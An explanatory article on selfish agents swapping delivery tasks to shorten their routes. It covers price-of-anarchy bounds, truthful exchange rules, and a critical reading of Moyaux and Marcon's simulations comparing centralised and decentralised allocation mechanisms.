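# Selfish agents who exchange tasks to shorten their routes: the price of anarchy and truthful exchange rules

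## The exchange game and how its losses are measured

Task exchange among self-interested agents is a problem in game theory and logistics. Each agent has a list of places to visit and wants only a short route for itself. Before setting out, the agents may trade items on their lists with one another. They may be couriers with overlapping territories, haulage firms, or software agents that plan deliveries for competing owners. Trading can shorten routes, but no agent is responsible for their total length, so trading can stop while much shorter combinations are still available. Researchers study how much unnecessary distance can remain and which exchange rules reduce it.

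The exchange game builds on the multiple travelling salesmen problem, in which a single planner divides a set of cities among several salesmen so that their combined distance is as short as possible. Moyaux and Marcon (2018), in *Cost of selfishness in the allocation of cities*, use nurses to show what changes when the salesmen have their own interests. A home-care service that employs its nurses can assign patients as it likes, so it faces the ordinary planning problem. Private nurses in an association have their own patients and play an exchange game, in which they exchange patients only when both nurses gain.

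### Agents, tasks and routes

All agents start from the same depot and return to it. The places they must visit are their tasks, which various authors call cities, letters, orders or requests. Each task belongs to exactly one agent at a time, and the set of tasks an agent holds before any trading is its endowment. An agent's private cost for a set of tasks X, written c(X), is the length of the shortest route that leaves the depot, visits everything in X and returns. Total cost is the sum of all the agents' route lengths and measures how well the group does. One agent's route does not affect the length of another's, unlike on congested roads, where each driver slows the others.

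Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, gave a general definition of this kind of situation. Their standard example has postmen who can trade letters at the post office, free of charge, before they start walking. The definition requires that having no tasks has zero cost and that adding tasks never lowers the cost, so c(X) ≤ c(Y) whenever X is part of Y. Route lengths meet the second condition because an agent with only the tasks in X could walk the shortest route through Y and skip the other stops.

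That inequality makes exchange difficult. The marginal cost of a task is the change in an agent's route cost when the agent adds or drops it. If an agent counts only distance, dropping a task never lengthens its route and adding one never shortens it. Moyaux and Marcon observe that such salesmen all want to get rid of their cities and none will accept any. The one exception is a task that lies exactly on a route the agent has to travel anyway, because its marginal cost is zero.

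In every other case the receiver wants something in return, such as another task or a side payment. In a one-for-one swap, two agents each give one task and receive one, and each agrees only if its own route gets shorter. With a side payment, the agent that saves a long trip can compensate the agent that makes the detour with money. Moyaux and Marcon also mention letting each city bring in some income for the salesman who visits it, so that a longer list can be worth having.

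Their model allows only one-for-one swaps. They defend this restriction with the triangle inequality: going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. They infer that no salesman would take more cities than he gives. The inequality supports only the weaker claim that a salesman is better off taking one city than taking that city and a second one. He may still gain by accepting two nearby cities in return for one that is far away. The one-for-one rule is therefore a convention of the game rather than a consequence of selfishness, and it causes a loss of its own.

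### Two optima and a ratio

The result of trading has two natural benchmarks, because it matters whether each agent must keep the same number of tasks. The unrestricted optimum is the lowest total cost over all divisions of the tasks, including those that leave an agent with none. The equal-number optimum is the lowest total cost when every agent must end with as many tasks as it began with. Since this restriction allows fewer divisions, the equal-number optimum can equal the unrestricted optimum but cannot be lower.

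Trading ends at a stable allocation, a division of tasks from which the rules allow no exchange that everyone involved would accept. The swap game always has a stable allocation, because every swap that two agents accept shortens both their routes and leaves all other routes unchanged. The total length therefore falls with each swap, so no division can recur, and there are only finitely many divisions. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) gives a related proof for agents who swap positions in a network. There, each agent's utility takes at most n values, one for each position, so it can rise at most n − 1 times, and in the anonymous version of the game swapping ends within about n² steps.

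A stable allocation is not necessarily a good one. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst stable allocation divided by the optimal total cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best stable allocation. A ratio of 1 means no loss. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the largest ratio over all its instances.

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009; first version 1999) introduced the price of anarchy, which measures how much performance a network loses when its users act selfishly. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou compared the optimum with the worst equilibrium, rather than the best as earlier work had done, because they wanted to know how much damage a deliberate lack of coordination does. They first called the measure the "coordination ratio", a name that faded after Papadimitriou used "price of anarchy" in 2001.

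Their equilibrium was a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This suits a user who picks a network link without asking anyone, but not an agent with a task to trade, who needs another agent to agree to take it. *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (Beynier, Maudet and colleagues, 2019) studies agents who each own one item and trade in pairs. It takes the worst case over the allocations in which such trading can end, instead of over Nash equilibria. The price of anarchy for task exchange is defined in the same way.

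The best equilibrium also matters because someone might propose it. In a game where players share the cost of building a network, *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) describes the best equilibrium as the obvious solution to propose. With one-for-one swaps, the equal-number optimum is always stable, because a swap that shortened two routes would lower a total that is already the lowest the rule permits. The price of stability measured against that optimum is therefore exactly 1. This makes the optimum look like a very attractive proposal, but agents with endowments may have good reason to reject it.

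Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, treats the price of anarchy as the loss from leaving a problem to decentralised decisions, and notes that it is only one way of computing such a loss. Another compares what an agent gets in equilibrium with what it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the exchange game, an agent can guarantee itself the route of its endowment by refusing to trade.

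An exchange rule that respects this guarantee is individually rational, meaning that no agent ends up worse off than if it had kept its endowment. A rule is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting its tasks or costs. If honesty is best whatever the others report, the rule is usually called strategyproof. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026), which deals with agents whose travel costs are private, calls this "dominant strategy incentive compatible". Together, individual rationality and incentive compatibility limit what a planner can do. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (2026) describes a designer who wants the lowest expected total cost but does not know what each task costs each agent, and who must let every agent keep its existing assignment if it wants to. If the designer could impose any allocation,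 the problem in that model would be a straightforward linear program.

### Four tasks on a line

In a small example, the depot is at 0 on a straight line, agent A holds tasks at 10 and 1, and agent B holds tasks at 11 and −11. A walks to 10 and back, passing 1 on the way, so its route is 20 long. B walks to 11 and back and then to −11 and back, so its route is 44 long. The total is 64.

With two tasks each, four one-for-one swaps are possible.

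| A gives | A receives | A's route | B's route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no swap | no swap | 20 | 44 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 | 22 | 42 | 64 |
| 10 | −11 | 24 | 22 | 46 |
| 1 | 11 | 22 | 24 | 46 |
| 1 | −11 | 42 | 22 | 64 |

A would lose from any of the four swaps. Both of B's tasks lie 11 from the depot, so receiving either one would make A walk at least 22 instead of 20. B would gain from every swap, by 20 or more in three cases, but A has no reason to agree. The endowments are therefore a stable allocation, and no trade takes place.

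The only other way for both agents to keep two tasks is to exchange their whole lists, which leaves the total at 64. The equal-number optimum is thus 46, where one agent has the tasks at 10 and 11 and the other has those at 1 and −11. The unrestricted optimum is 44. Any division requires a trip to 11 and back and a trip to −11 and back, each of which takes 22, and the total is exactly 44 if A has the tasks at 1, 10 and 11 and B has only the one at −11.

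The price of anarchy in this example is 64/46, or about 1.39, against the equal-number optimum and 64/44, or about 1.45, against the unrestricted optimum. The price of stability against the equal-number optimum is necessarily 1, but this does not help A and B, because A would refuse both versions of the 46 allocation. A walks 20 now and would walk 22 with 10 and 11, or 24 with 1 and −11.

In this example, any rule that keeps the numbers equal, involves no money and respects A's right to its endowment has to leave the total at 64, however well A and B search. Beynier and colleagues found the same obstacle in their market of single items. They score an allocation by the average rank of what the agents hold, with n points for a first choice among n items and one point for a last choice. For this score, the price of anarchy of swapping approaches 2 as the market grows. In the instance that proves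 it, every individually rational procedure has to return the initial allocation unchanged. Swapping did much better than this worst case when they simulated markets of up to 60 agents with random preferences and random starting allocations. It reached more than 90% of the best possible average rank under one way of generating the preferences and more than 96% under another.

### Three sources of loss

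The total of 64 on the line is 20 above the lowest possible total, 44. Part of that gap comes from the rule that fixes how many tasks each agent holds. Under that rule, even a planner with full control over A and B could not get the total below 46, so the rule raises the lowest possible total by 2.

The other 18, from 46 up to 64, arise because the agents stop trading before they reach a better division that the rule allows. In this example they stop because A would need compensation. With side payments, B could pay A any amount between 2 and 20 to take the task at 11 in exchange for the one at 1. Both would be better off, and the total would fall to 46.

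Trading can also stop early because the permitted deals are too small. Beynier and colleagues give a case with three agents, each holding its second choice while another agent holds its first. If all three pass their items round in a circle, everyone gets a first choice. No two of them can trade, because in each pair one agent would receive the item it likes least. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues establish which classes of deals are sufficient and necessary to guarantee a socially optimal outcome. A procedure may also fail to try every swap that two agents would accept, in which case it ends at an allocation that is not even stable.

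The split into 2 and 18 depends on which obstacle one removes first. Suppose A and B drop the rule on numbers but still use no money and still need each other's consent. A can then hand both its tasks to B, provided B agrees to a trade that leaves its own route unchanged. B already passes 1 and 10 on its way to 11, so its route stays at 44, and since A has nothing left to do, the total is 44. By this reckoning the rule on numbers accounts for the entire 20. Both calculations are correct. Comparing the two optima shows how much distance the rule adds when a planner assigns the tasks, while the gift to B shows how much it adds when the agents must agree.

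False reports are a separate source of loss, and they can waste distance even where the rules would permit the optimum. Suppose A can pay B to take over the tasks at 10 and 1. B would travel no extra distance, while A would save 20. B cannot see A's list and has no reason to admit that it needs no compensation. If B says it needs 15, A pays, the total distance still falls to 44, and the lie only moves money from A to B. If B says 25, A declines and the total stays at 64. Lies about the tasks themselves can be as tempting as lies about the extra distance. *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (2026) studies competitors who trade copies of goods, and proves that no protocol that continues until no feasible exchange remains can make honest reporting an equilibrium in every case. In the proof, an agent pretends to hold less than it does, so the protocol schedules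 more exchanges for it and fewer for its rivals.

A published "cost of selfishness" may measure any of these losses or a mixture of them. Moyaux and Marcon report that selfishness makes the total route about 30% longer than the unrestricted optimum with five salesmen and 60% longer with nine. For the larger instances, they could not compute the equal-number optimum within the time limit, so they took the figures from the level at which one of their trading procedures flattens out. The percentages therefore combine the losses from the fixed-number rule and from early stopping, without separating the two. They include no loss from false reports, because the simulated salesmen follow the procedure as written.

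Their equal-number benchmark is the lowest total that keeps each salesman's number of tasks fixed, with no check that each salesman gains on his endowment. On the line it would be 46, from an allocation that A rejects. With the same four tasks and two agents, a researcher could report a loss from selfishness of 5%, 39% or 45%, depending on which two of the totals 44, 46 and 64 are compared.

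## Salesmen who swap cities one for one

Moyaux and Marcon used simulation to estimate how much distance selfish swapping usually wastes, which one example on a line cannot show. Their simulated salesmen solved the same 130 problems under seven arrangements, ranging from no trade to full central planning. The work appeared as a preprint in 2018, and the 2020 journal version has the same main figures.

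Moyaux and Marcon asked whether one authority should assign the work or the workers should divide it among themselves. They think people too often make this choice by intuition. Earlier market-style methods had come very close to the best total, with a median only 1.7% above it in tests by Kivelevitch and colleagues (2013). But an agent in that method can take another agent's cities without permission, so Moyaux and Marcon regard it as a way of spreading a calculation over several computers, not as a model of people.

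### A travelling salesmen problem with owners

Moyaux and Marcon assume that each salesman minimises the length of his own route, and they take the sum of those lengths as the group's result. The ordinary problem minimises this same sum, so the totals are comparable.

They also assume that each salesman starts with cities of his own. Salesmen who care only about distance would never compete for cities in a common pool, so each needs a starting list that he wants to improve. In the private nurse example, each nurse starts with patients who chose her or came to her through a physician.

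The third assumption is that salesmen swap cities one for one. The triangle inequality does not rule out every unequal trade, but Moyaux and Marcon also argue against such trades on grounds of privacy. A salesman who cannot see another's list does not know which cities the other could add without lengthening his route, so he will have trouble persuading the other to take more cities than he gives. Swaps of two for two or three for three would avoid this problem equally well. Moyaux and Marcon accept that these could lead to better divisions of the cities, but left them out because the number of possible packages grows very quickly.

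Finally, they assume that messages between salesmen take no time, and count only the seconds that CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, spends on calculations. This favours arrangements with many rounds of negotiation.

### Seven ways to divide the cities

Two of the seven arrangements are benchmarks. In NoRealloc nobody trades, and each salesman finds the shortest route through his endowment. In FullCentr a planner solves the ordinary problem and may give each salesman any number of cities, but at least one.

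In OptDecentr, a planner also minimises the total, but each salesman must end with as many cities as he began with. Moyaux and Marcon use the solution, called the equal-number optimum, as the best result that any system of one-for-one swaps could reach.

In Cluster, the salesmen send all their cities to a central authority, which sorts them into groups of neighbouring cities. Each group is the size of one salesman's endowment. The authority chooses the groups to minimise the largest distance between any two cities in the same group. The salesmen then plan their own routes. The authority does not calculate route lengths or check whether a salesman gains.

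The auction works in rounds. Every salesman hands the auctioneer the city whose removal would shorten his route most. The auctioneer announces all these cities, and each salesman reports how much distance each city would add to his remaining route. The auctioneer then divides the cities so that the total distance is as low as possible without making anyone's route longer in that round. A salesman can hold back a city for good, for instance because an important client lives there. Three or more salesmen can also pass cities around in a circle, which sometimes works when no two of them could trade.

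CNP is named after the Contract Net Protocol, a procedure for announcing tasks and collecting bids, but this version involves no payments. One salesman announces a city, and each of the others who wants it offers one of his own cities in return. The announcer accepts the offer that shortens his route most, or none if they all make it longer. In P2P, short for peer to peer, two salesmen negotiate directly.

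| Mechanism | Who divides the cities | Equal numbers required | Salesmen can refuse a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCentr | planner | no | no |
| OptDecentr | planner | yes | no |
| Cluster | planner, then salesmen plan routes | yes | no |
| Auction | auctioneer | yes | yes |
| CNP | one salesman and several bidders | yes | yes |
| P2P | two salesmen | yes | yes |
| NoRealloc | nobody | yes | no trade |

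Only Auction, CNP and P2P let a salesman act in his own interest. In OptDecentr and Cluster, he may receive a list he would have rejected.

### One round of P2P

*Organisations (de-)centralised to a greater or lesser degree for allocating cities* (Moyaux, 2022) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The depot is at (0, 0). One salesman, the host, has cities at (100, 50) and (0, 200), and his shortest route is 492 long. The other, the guest, has cities at (50, 200), (50, 150) and (200, 150), and his route is 616 long. A round of the selfish version of P2P goes as follows.

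1. The host invites the guest to trade.
2. The guest works out which city he would most like to lose, leaving out any that he has already proposed to this host. Dropping (200, 150) would save him 202, so he offers it.
3. The host looks for a city to give in return. Dropping (0, 200) would save him most, 268. If he finds no exchange that shortens his route, he declines and the round ends.
4. If the host makes an offer, the guest calculates his route without the city he gave and with the one he would receive. He accepts if the new route is shorter than the old one.
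5. After an accepted swap, both salesmen update their routes, and the host clears his record of past proposals so that he can offer this guest any city again.

Swapping (0, 200) for (200, 150) would shorten the guest's route by 158 but lengthen the host's by 11. A selfish host would therefore refuse, even though the swap would reduce the total length by 147.

| Division | Host's route | Guest's route | Total |
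|---|---|---|---|
| Endowments | 492 | 616 | 1,108 |
| Swap (0, 200) for (200, 150) | 503 | 458 | 961 |
| Swap (100, 50) for (50, 200) | 456 | 561 | 1,017 |
| Host gives (0, 200) and takes nothing | 224 | 687 | 911 |
| Guest visits all five cities | 0 | 690 | 690 |

The swap that the host refuses would lead to the equal-number optimum, a total of 961. Both salesmen would accept only one of the six possible swaps, the host's (100, 50) for the guest's (50, 200), which brings the total to 1,017. No further swap would help them both, so trading ends about 6% above the equal-number optimum.

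P2P finds this swap only if the two salesmen propose these cities in the same round, but neither city is its owner's first choice to give away. Two salesmen who each hold five cities have 25 possible swaps. Neither proposes the same city to the same partner twice until a successful trade clears the record of proposals, so they can try at most five of these swaps before then. P2P can therefore stop before it reaches a stable allocation.

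### The test problems

All the test problems come from CH130, a set of 130 points in TSPLIB, a public library of travelling salesman problems. Moyaux and Marcon kept the horizontal coordinates in order and shifted the list of vertical coordinates by one place at a time, which produced 130 different maps. For each problem size, they took as many points as they needed from the start of the list and made the first one the depot. They ran the problems with five and with nine salesmen.

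The maps all reuse the same 130 horizontal and 130 vertical coordinates, so they are less varied than 130 independent maps would be. The endowments are also artificial because, according to Moyaux, the salesmen received cities one at a time in rotation. Nearby cities therefore usually start with different owners, which leaves plenty to gain from trade. Nurses who already work in separate districts would start with shorter routes.

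The simulations ran one calculation at a time on 17 identical computers in a student laboratory. Moyaux and Marcon then worked out how long each procedure would have taken if the salesmen had calculated in parallel. In their example of Auction, three salesmen take 5, 7 and 4 milliseconds to choose a city and 15, 13 and 11 to bid, and the auctioneer takes 27 to decide. The round takes 82 milliseconds in sequence but only 7 + 15 + 27 = 49 in parallel, because choosing and bidding each take only as long as the slowest salesman needs.

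For each problem, they divided a mechanism's total by a benchmark's total. They report the median of the 130 ratios and the ninth decile, the value that 90% of the ratios do not exceed.

### Gaps of 5% to 20%

In the main experiment, Moyaux and Marcon gave each mechanism up to 24 hours per problem and added cities until one failed to finish. OptDecentr failed first. With nine salesmen and 22 cities, fewer than two and a half cities each, it could no longer find the optimum for every map.

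On the problems that OptDecentr could solve, the median totals levelled off at about 5% above the equal-number optimum for Cluster, 11% for CNP, 12% for P2P and 20% for Auction. These levels were the same for five and nine salesmen, and the 90th percentiles were slightly higher.

The 11% to 20% for CNP, P2P and Auction come closest to measuring what is lost when each salesman decides for himself. They arise both because salesmen refuse some swaps that would lower the total, as the host does in the small example, and because they never try some others. Moyaux and Marcon mention only the untried swaps, concluding that the decentralised mechanisms do not explore every possible exchange. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, because it included no mechanism that searched all the swaps and also respected every refusal.

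Cluster's 5% arises because the authority groups cities by their distance from one another, not by the routes that visit them. Refusals play no part, since the salesmen have no say in the division. Auction allows circular exchanges, but these did not make up for other limits, such as the rule that each salesman can offer only one city per round.

These gaps come from problems in which nine salesmen had about two cities each. We do not know whether they persist with ten or twenty cities each, because OptDecentr provides no optimum to compare with at that size.

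### Where 30% and 60% come from

The comparison with FullCentr had not levelled off when the 24-hour experiment reached its limit, so Moyaux and Marcon ran larger problems and cut the time to 30 minutes. With five salesmen, OptDecentr found the optimum only when there were fewer than six cities per salesman. With nine salesmen, it did so only when there were fewer than four. On larger problems, the solutions it stopped with were worse than those of other mechanisms.

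The paper has no figure for the equal-number optimum, so it uses Auction's results as an upper bound. A one-for-one swap leaves each salesman's number of cities unchanged, so the total that swapping reaches cannot be lower than the equal-number optimum. Auction's median levelled off at about 130% of FullCentr's total with five salesmen and 160% with nine. The paper concludes that the equal-number optimum is at most 30% and 60% above the ordinary optimum, respectively. The abstract omits "at most" and presents the two figures as the effect of selfishness.

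The choice of Auction makes the bound loose. Moyaux and Marcon first propose Cluster for this, because it is the best of the decentralised mechanisms, but then quote the level for Auction. On the small problems, Auction was 20% above the equal-number optimum. If that gap also held on the larger problems, the equal-number optimum would be about 8% above FullCentr with five salesmen (1.30/1.20) and 33% above it with nine (1.60/1.20). But on the larger problems Auction did about as well as CNP and P2P, and using their gap of 11% to 12% instead gives roughly 16% and 43%. These are rough estimates, since medians of ratios do not divide exactly, but they suggest that a good part of the published 30% and 60% comes from the trading procedure.

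FullCentr also had only 30 minutes, which could cause an error in the other direction. If it stopped before finding the optimum, the true ratios are higher. Moyaux and Marcon report that it was much quicker than OptDecentr and that no mechanism beat it, but this does not prove that it always found the optimum.

### The cost of equal numbers

Whatever their exact size, the 30% and 60% mainly measure how much the equal-number rule increases the total route length. In both FullCentr and OptDecentr, a planner minimises this total and ignores refusals. The two differ only in the number of cities each salesman must have.

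This difference matters because the lowest total usually comes from a very uneven division. All the salesmen start from the same depot, so joining two routes into one never increases the total length. If salesmen could stay at home, the best plan would be to send one salesman to every city, as in the small example, where a single route of 690 covers all five. FullCentr requires each salesman to visit at least one city, so its total can be well above the optimum that allows empty lists. In the example its total is 911, which is 32% higher. Even so, FullCentr can give one salesman a single city near the depot and leave the long trips to others. *Equitable Routing* (2024) describes the same feature of the ordinary problem, in which a route may consist of only the depot and one target.

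When every salesman must have the same number of cities, more of them have to make the long trips. Suppose nine salesmen have two cities each. Eight of the 18 cities are right beside the depot, and the other ten are clustered 10 km away. FullCentr gives eight salesmen one nearby city each and sends the ninth to all ten distant ones, for a total distance of about 20 km. If everyone must have two cities, at least five salesmen have to travel to the distant cluster, and the total is about 100 km, five times as long, even though nobody has behaved selfishly. This also explains why the published figure is higher for nine salesmen than for five.

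Planners sometimes impose such a rule. *SOM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Solving MinMax Multiple-TSP* (2019) treats a low total distance and balanced workloads as separate goals, and mentions limiting the number of cities per salesman as one way to balance the work. An employer who spread the work among his nurses this way would therefore add much of the same extra travel.

The benchmark also omits the loss that selfishness causes when salesmen refuse a division. Moyaux and Marcon say its solution satisfies the salesmen's selfishness, but in the small example that solution would be the division with a total of 961, which the host refuses. None of the seven mechanisms computes the best division that all the salesmen would accept, which can be worse than the equal-number optimum.

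Moyaux and Marcon's conclusion that the authority's power to coerce matters more than the degree of centralisation has a similar weakness. They infer it from a 30-minute experiment in which FullCentr did best, followed by OptDecentr where it had enough time, then Cluster, then Auction, CNP and P2P at about the same level, and finally NoRealloc. Part of this order is true by definition, because a planner with fewer restrictions cannot have a worse optimum. Cluster's lead over Auction is an experimental finding, but it could have several causes. The authority in Cluster sees every city, rearranges all of them at once and needs nobody's consent, while an auctioneer sees one city per salesman in each round. The experiment does not show which of these differences produces the shorter routes.

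The results also depend on the salesmen being honest. In Auction, a salesman could exaggerate the extra distance to a city he does not want so that the auctioneer gives it to someone else, but the simulated salesmen never do this.

The figures also do not estimate the price of anarchy. Each run ends in one division, which may not be the worst possible, and the published ratio is the median over 130 maps. Even the ninth decile leaves out the 13 worst maps.

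### Salesmen who minimise the total

To find out how much selfishness contributes, Moyaux ran the mechanisms in the 2022 paper with salesmen who want the lowest total, whatever happens to their own routes. These salesmen exchange the same kinds of messages in the same order, but their messages contain more information.

In the new version of P2P, two salesmen each propose a city, as before, and tell each other how much distance the proposed cities would add to their routes. They then choose the outcome with the shortest total distance from four options: each keeps his own city, they swap, or one of the two takes both. Each salesman must keep at least one city. In the small example, the guest takes both (0, 200) and (200, 150). This shortens the host's route by 268 and gives the total of 911, but a selfish guest would never agree to it because his own route grows by 71.

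The distance that two cities add to a route together can differ from the sum of what each adds alone. For the guest, (0, 200) alone would add 44 and (200, 150) alone would add 202, a total of 246, but both together add 273. The salesmen therefore have to report the added distance for the pair as well as for each city. The selfish versions never needed the figure for the pair.

Moyaux repeated the 30-minute experiment with two and with nine salesmen. The nine-salesmen problems had the same maps and endowments as in the earlier study. The benchmark was FullCentr, renamed Centr, and Cluster had two versions with different grouping formulas. The percentages below show how far each total was above the benchmark. For two salesmen, they are the levels at which the ratios settled. The ratios for nine salesmen had not yet settled, so those percentages are for six cities per salesman.

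| Mechanism | 2 salesmen, median | 2 salesmen, ninth decile | 9 salesmen, median | 9 salesmen, ninth decile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 10% | 20% | 25% | 38% |
| P2P | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| CNP | 10% | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| Cluster, both versions | 17% | 30% | 45% | 68% |
| NoRealloc | 40% | 50% | 60% | 78% |

With nine salesmen, trading ended with a total 25% to 45% above the planner's, even though no salesman was selfish or had to keep a fixed number of cities. The salesmen would have accepted any improvement, so this loss comes entirely from the trading procedures, which consider only a few cities per round. Self-interest therefore does not explain every gap between traders and a planner.

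In the last row, nine salesmen who never trade have a median total 60% above the ordinary optimum, which matches the earlier figure. Their endowments satisfy the equal-number rule, so the rule adds at most 60% to the optimal total at this size, even without swaps. The level that Moyaux and Marcon quote for Auction may refer to other numbers of cities, but a bound that holds at this size without any trading is little evidence of how much selfishness lengthens the routes.

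The ranking of the mechanisms also changed. With selfish salesmen, Cluster was the best of the decentralised mechanisms, CNP and Auction were about equal, and P2P was slightly worse. With cooperative salesmen, Auction came first and P2P second, while Cluster fell to the bottom, just above no trade. P2P has no central authority but outperformed Cluster, so more central control no longer went with shorter routes.

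Moyaux suspects that the ranking changed because the selfish mechanisms never consider giving one salesman two cities. The salesmen's right to reject exchanges could also explain the change. Among selfish salesmen, Cluster had an advantage because its authority could impose a division, while the other mechanisms lost every exchange that somebody rejected. When all the salesmen want the lowest total, nobody rejects a useful exchange, so Cluster loses that advantage but still ignores route lengths. The experiment changed both the possible exchanges and the salesmen's aims, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

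### When the planner runs out of time

A planner's advantage depends on having enough time to solve one large problem, while each salesman solves small ones. To find the time limit at which this advantage disappears, Moyaux gave nine cooperative salesmen 120 cities on 26 new maps, with most of the cities near the centre. He started with a limit of 30 minutes and halved it repeatedly down to 3.5 seconds, then tested the range below 14 seconds in smaller steps.

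With more than 28 seconds, the planner did best, and the other mechanisms ranked as they had before. With less than 7 seconds, the planner did worst, and even salesmen who kept their endowments had shorter routes. One version of Cluster now had the lowest median total, followed by Auction and P2P, then CNP and the other version of Cluster. Between 7 and 28 seconds, the planner beat some of the decentralised mechanisms but not others.

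A similar reversal had occurred in the selfish version at a fixed limit of 30 minutes. With nine salesmen, OptDecentr was the best of the mechanisms that keep the numbers equal on problems with fewer than 37 places, including the depot, but on problems with more than 46, every mechanism except NoRealloc outperformed it. The equal-number rule makes the planner's problem much harder to solve, so OptDecentr ran out of time on far smaller problems than FullCentr did.

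These thresholds depend on the solver and the computers. Messages take no time in the simulation, so the salesmen would need longer in practice, and the planner would still be the better choice at time limits somewhat below 7 seconds. A dispatcher with half an hour to plan the day's visits has little reason to worry about the reversal in the ordinary problem, but it matters more when new requests arrive every few seconds.

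Moyaux and Marcon had planned to study salesmen who earn different amounts from different cities and weigh that income against distance. Moyaux later wanted to compare central and decentralised food delivery by bicycle. Neither study appears in dblp's publication list *Thierry Moyaux*, which runs to February 2026 and includes the 2022 paper only as a preprint. The group has since turned to hospitals. In *Investigating (de-)centralized decision-making scenarios in Hospital Mergers using Multidimensional Knapsack Problems*, Jlassi, Moyaux and colleagues compare a lead hospital that allocates resources for a whole group with hospitals that each decide for themselves. In *Enhancing Emergency Department Efficiency*, Florencia, Schlecht and colleagues study decentralised scheduling in emergency departments.

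## The worst case for one-for-one swaps: drivers and districts

The simulations of Moyaux and Marcon show how much excess distance swapping usually leaves on random maps, but not how much it can leave in the worst case. Suppose that m drivers share a depot and each holds k tasks. Distances obey the triangle inequality, and two drivers swap one task for another only if both their routes get strictly shorter. When no such swap remains, the total distance can be as much as k times that of the best allocation with k tasks per driver, but never more. This bound follows from a short calculation, though it does not seem to appear in the literature on swap games.

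### Why the ratio cannot exceed k

Let d be a task's distance from the depot and D the sum of these distances over all mk tasks. A driver could return to the depot after every task, travelling 2d for each one. His shortest route is no longer than that, so the total length of the routes in any allocation is at most 2D.

He must also travel at least to his farthest task and back. The farthest of k distances is at least as large as their average, so his route is at least 2/k times the sum of his tasks' distances. The drivers' routes therefore total at least 2D/k. This holds for every allocation that gives each driver k tasks, including the equal-number optimum. The ratio between the two limits is k.

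The lower limit is well known in vehicle routing, where k is the number of customers a vehicle can serve on one tour. Friggstad and Mömke (2025), in *Approximating Multiple-Depot Capacitated Vehicle Routing via LP Rounding*, call it the "radial lower bound" and credit it to Haimovich and Rinnooy Kan (1985). If the drivers hold different numbers of tasks, the argument still works when k is the largest number held by any driver.

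When there are few drivers, their number sets a tighter limit. A single driver could visit every task by travelling all the optimal routes one after another. No driver's shortest route is therefore longer than the optimal total, so m drivers together travel at most m times that total. For example, two drivers with fifty tasks each travel at most twice the optimal distance.

Both limits hold whether or not the allocation is stable. Even drivers who have already made every useful swap can still end up exactly at k.

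### Three drivers who cannot trade

Three districts lie at distance L from the depot, each on its own road, so the only way from one district to another is through the depot. Each district contains two tasks next to each other. Each of three drivers holds two tasks, one in each of two different districts.

| Driver | Districts before | Route | Districts after a three-way exchange | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
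| A | 1 and 2 | 4L | 2 and 2 | 2L |
| B | 2 and 3 | 4L | 3 and 3 | 2L |
| C | 3 and 1 | 4L | 1 and 1 | 2L |
| Total | | 12L | | 6L |

A can shorten his route only by getting both tasks in one district. He could offer B his task in district 1 for B's task in district 2. A would then drive 2L, but B would have tasks in districts 1 and 3 and still drive 4L, so B has no reason to agree. If B instead gets both tasks in district 2, A gains nothing. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the allocation is stable at twice the equal-number optimum.

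The drivers reach that optimum if A gives his task in district 1 to C, C gives his task in district 3 to B, and B gives his task in district 2 to A. All three routes become 2L shorter, so every driver gains. In the earlier example with four tasks on a line, the agents could not reach the optimum because it would have left one of them worse off. Here the only obstacle is that the exchange needs three drivers and a swap involves only two.

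Allowing larger exchanges would solve this case but would not improve the worst case for k = 2. Suppose n districts form a ring and each of n drivers has one task in each of two neighbouring districts, with a different pair for each driver. Only an exchange among all n drivers then benefits everyone who takes part. Removing one driver and his two tasks leaves two districts with one task each. Any group of the remaining drivers has at least one task that is the only one it has in that district, and whoever takes that task still drives 4L. No group can therefore agree on an exchange that shortens all its members' routes. The total is 4(n − 1)L, while the equal-number optimum is 2nL. With 20 districts, that is 76L against 40L, a ratio of 1.9, and the ratio approaches 2 as n grows.

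Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, found the same for agents who own one item each and score items by rank, as in the single-item market described earlier. In a stable allocation, at least one agent in every pair prefers its own item to the other's. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the scores add up to at least n(n + 1)/2, about half the maximum of n². The price of anarchy is 2, whether the agents trade in pairs or in longer cycles.

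Their simulations suggest that useful cycles often remain after all the swaps. With random preferences, about 75% of runs with 10 agents ended in an allocation that no exchange could improve for some agents without hurting others. The share fell to about half with 14 agents and almost zero with 30 or more. Larger exchanges may still add little to the average. In markets where all preferences follow a common ordering of the items, Beynier and colleagues also allowed exchanges among three agents, and the average rank did not improve noticeably.

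### Seven drivers, and then any number

When each driver has three tasks, reaching the bound requires a stable allocation whose total route length is three times the optimum. A driver gains from a swap only if he receives a task in a district where he keeps another one. Both drivers can gain only if they share two districts, so that each can combine tasks in a different one. If no two drivers share more than one district, no swap can help both, and the allocation is stable.

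The Fano plane has this property. It is a geometry of seven points and seven lines in which each line contains three points and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The points represent districts, each again at distance L on its own road, and the lines represent drivers.

| Driver | Districts |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |
| D | 4, 5, 7 |
| E | 5, 6, 1 |
| F | 6, 7, 2 |
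| G | 7, 1, 3 |

Each driver visits three districts and drives 6L, for a total of 42L. Each district contains three tasks, so the drivers could take one whole district each and drive 14L in all, which makes the ratio 3. A and B share only district 2. If A takes B's task there and gives up the one in district 1, A saves 2L, but B still has to visit three districts.

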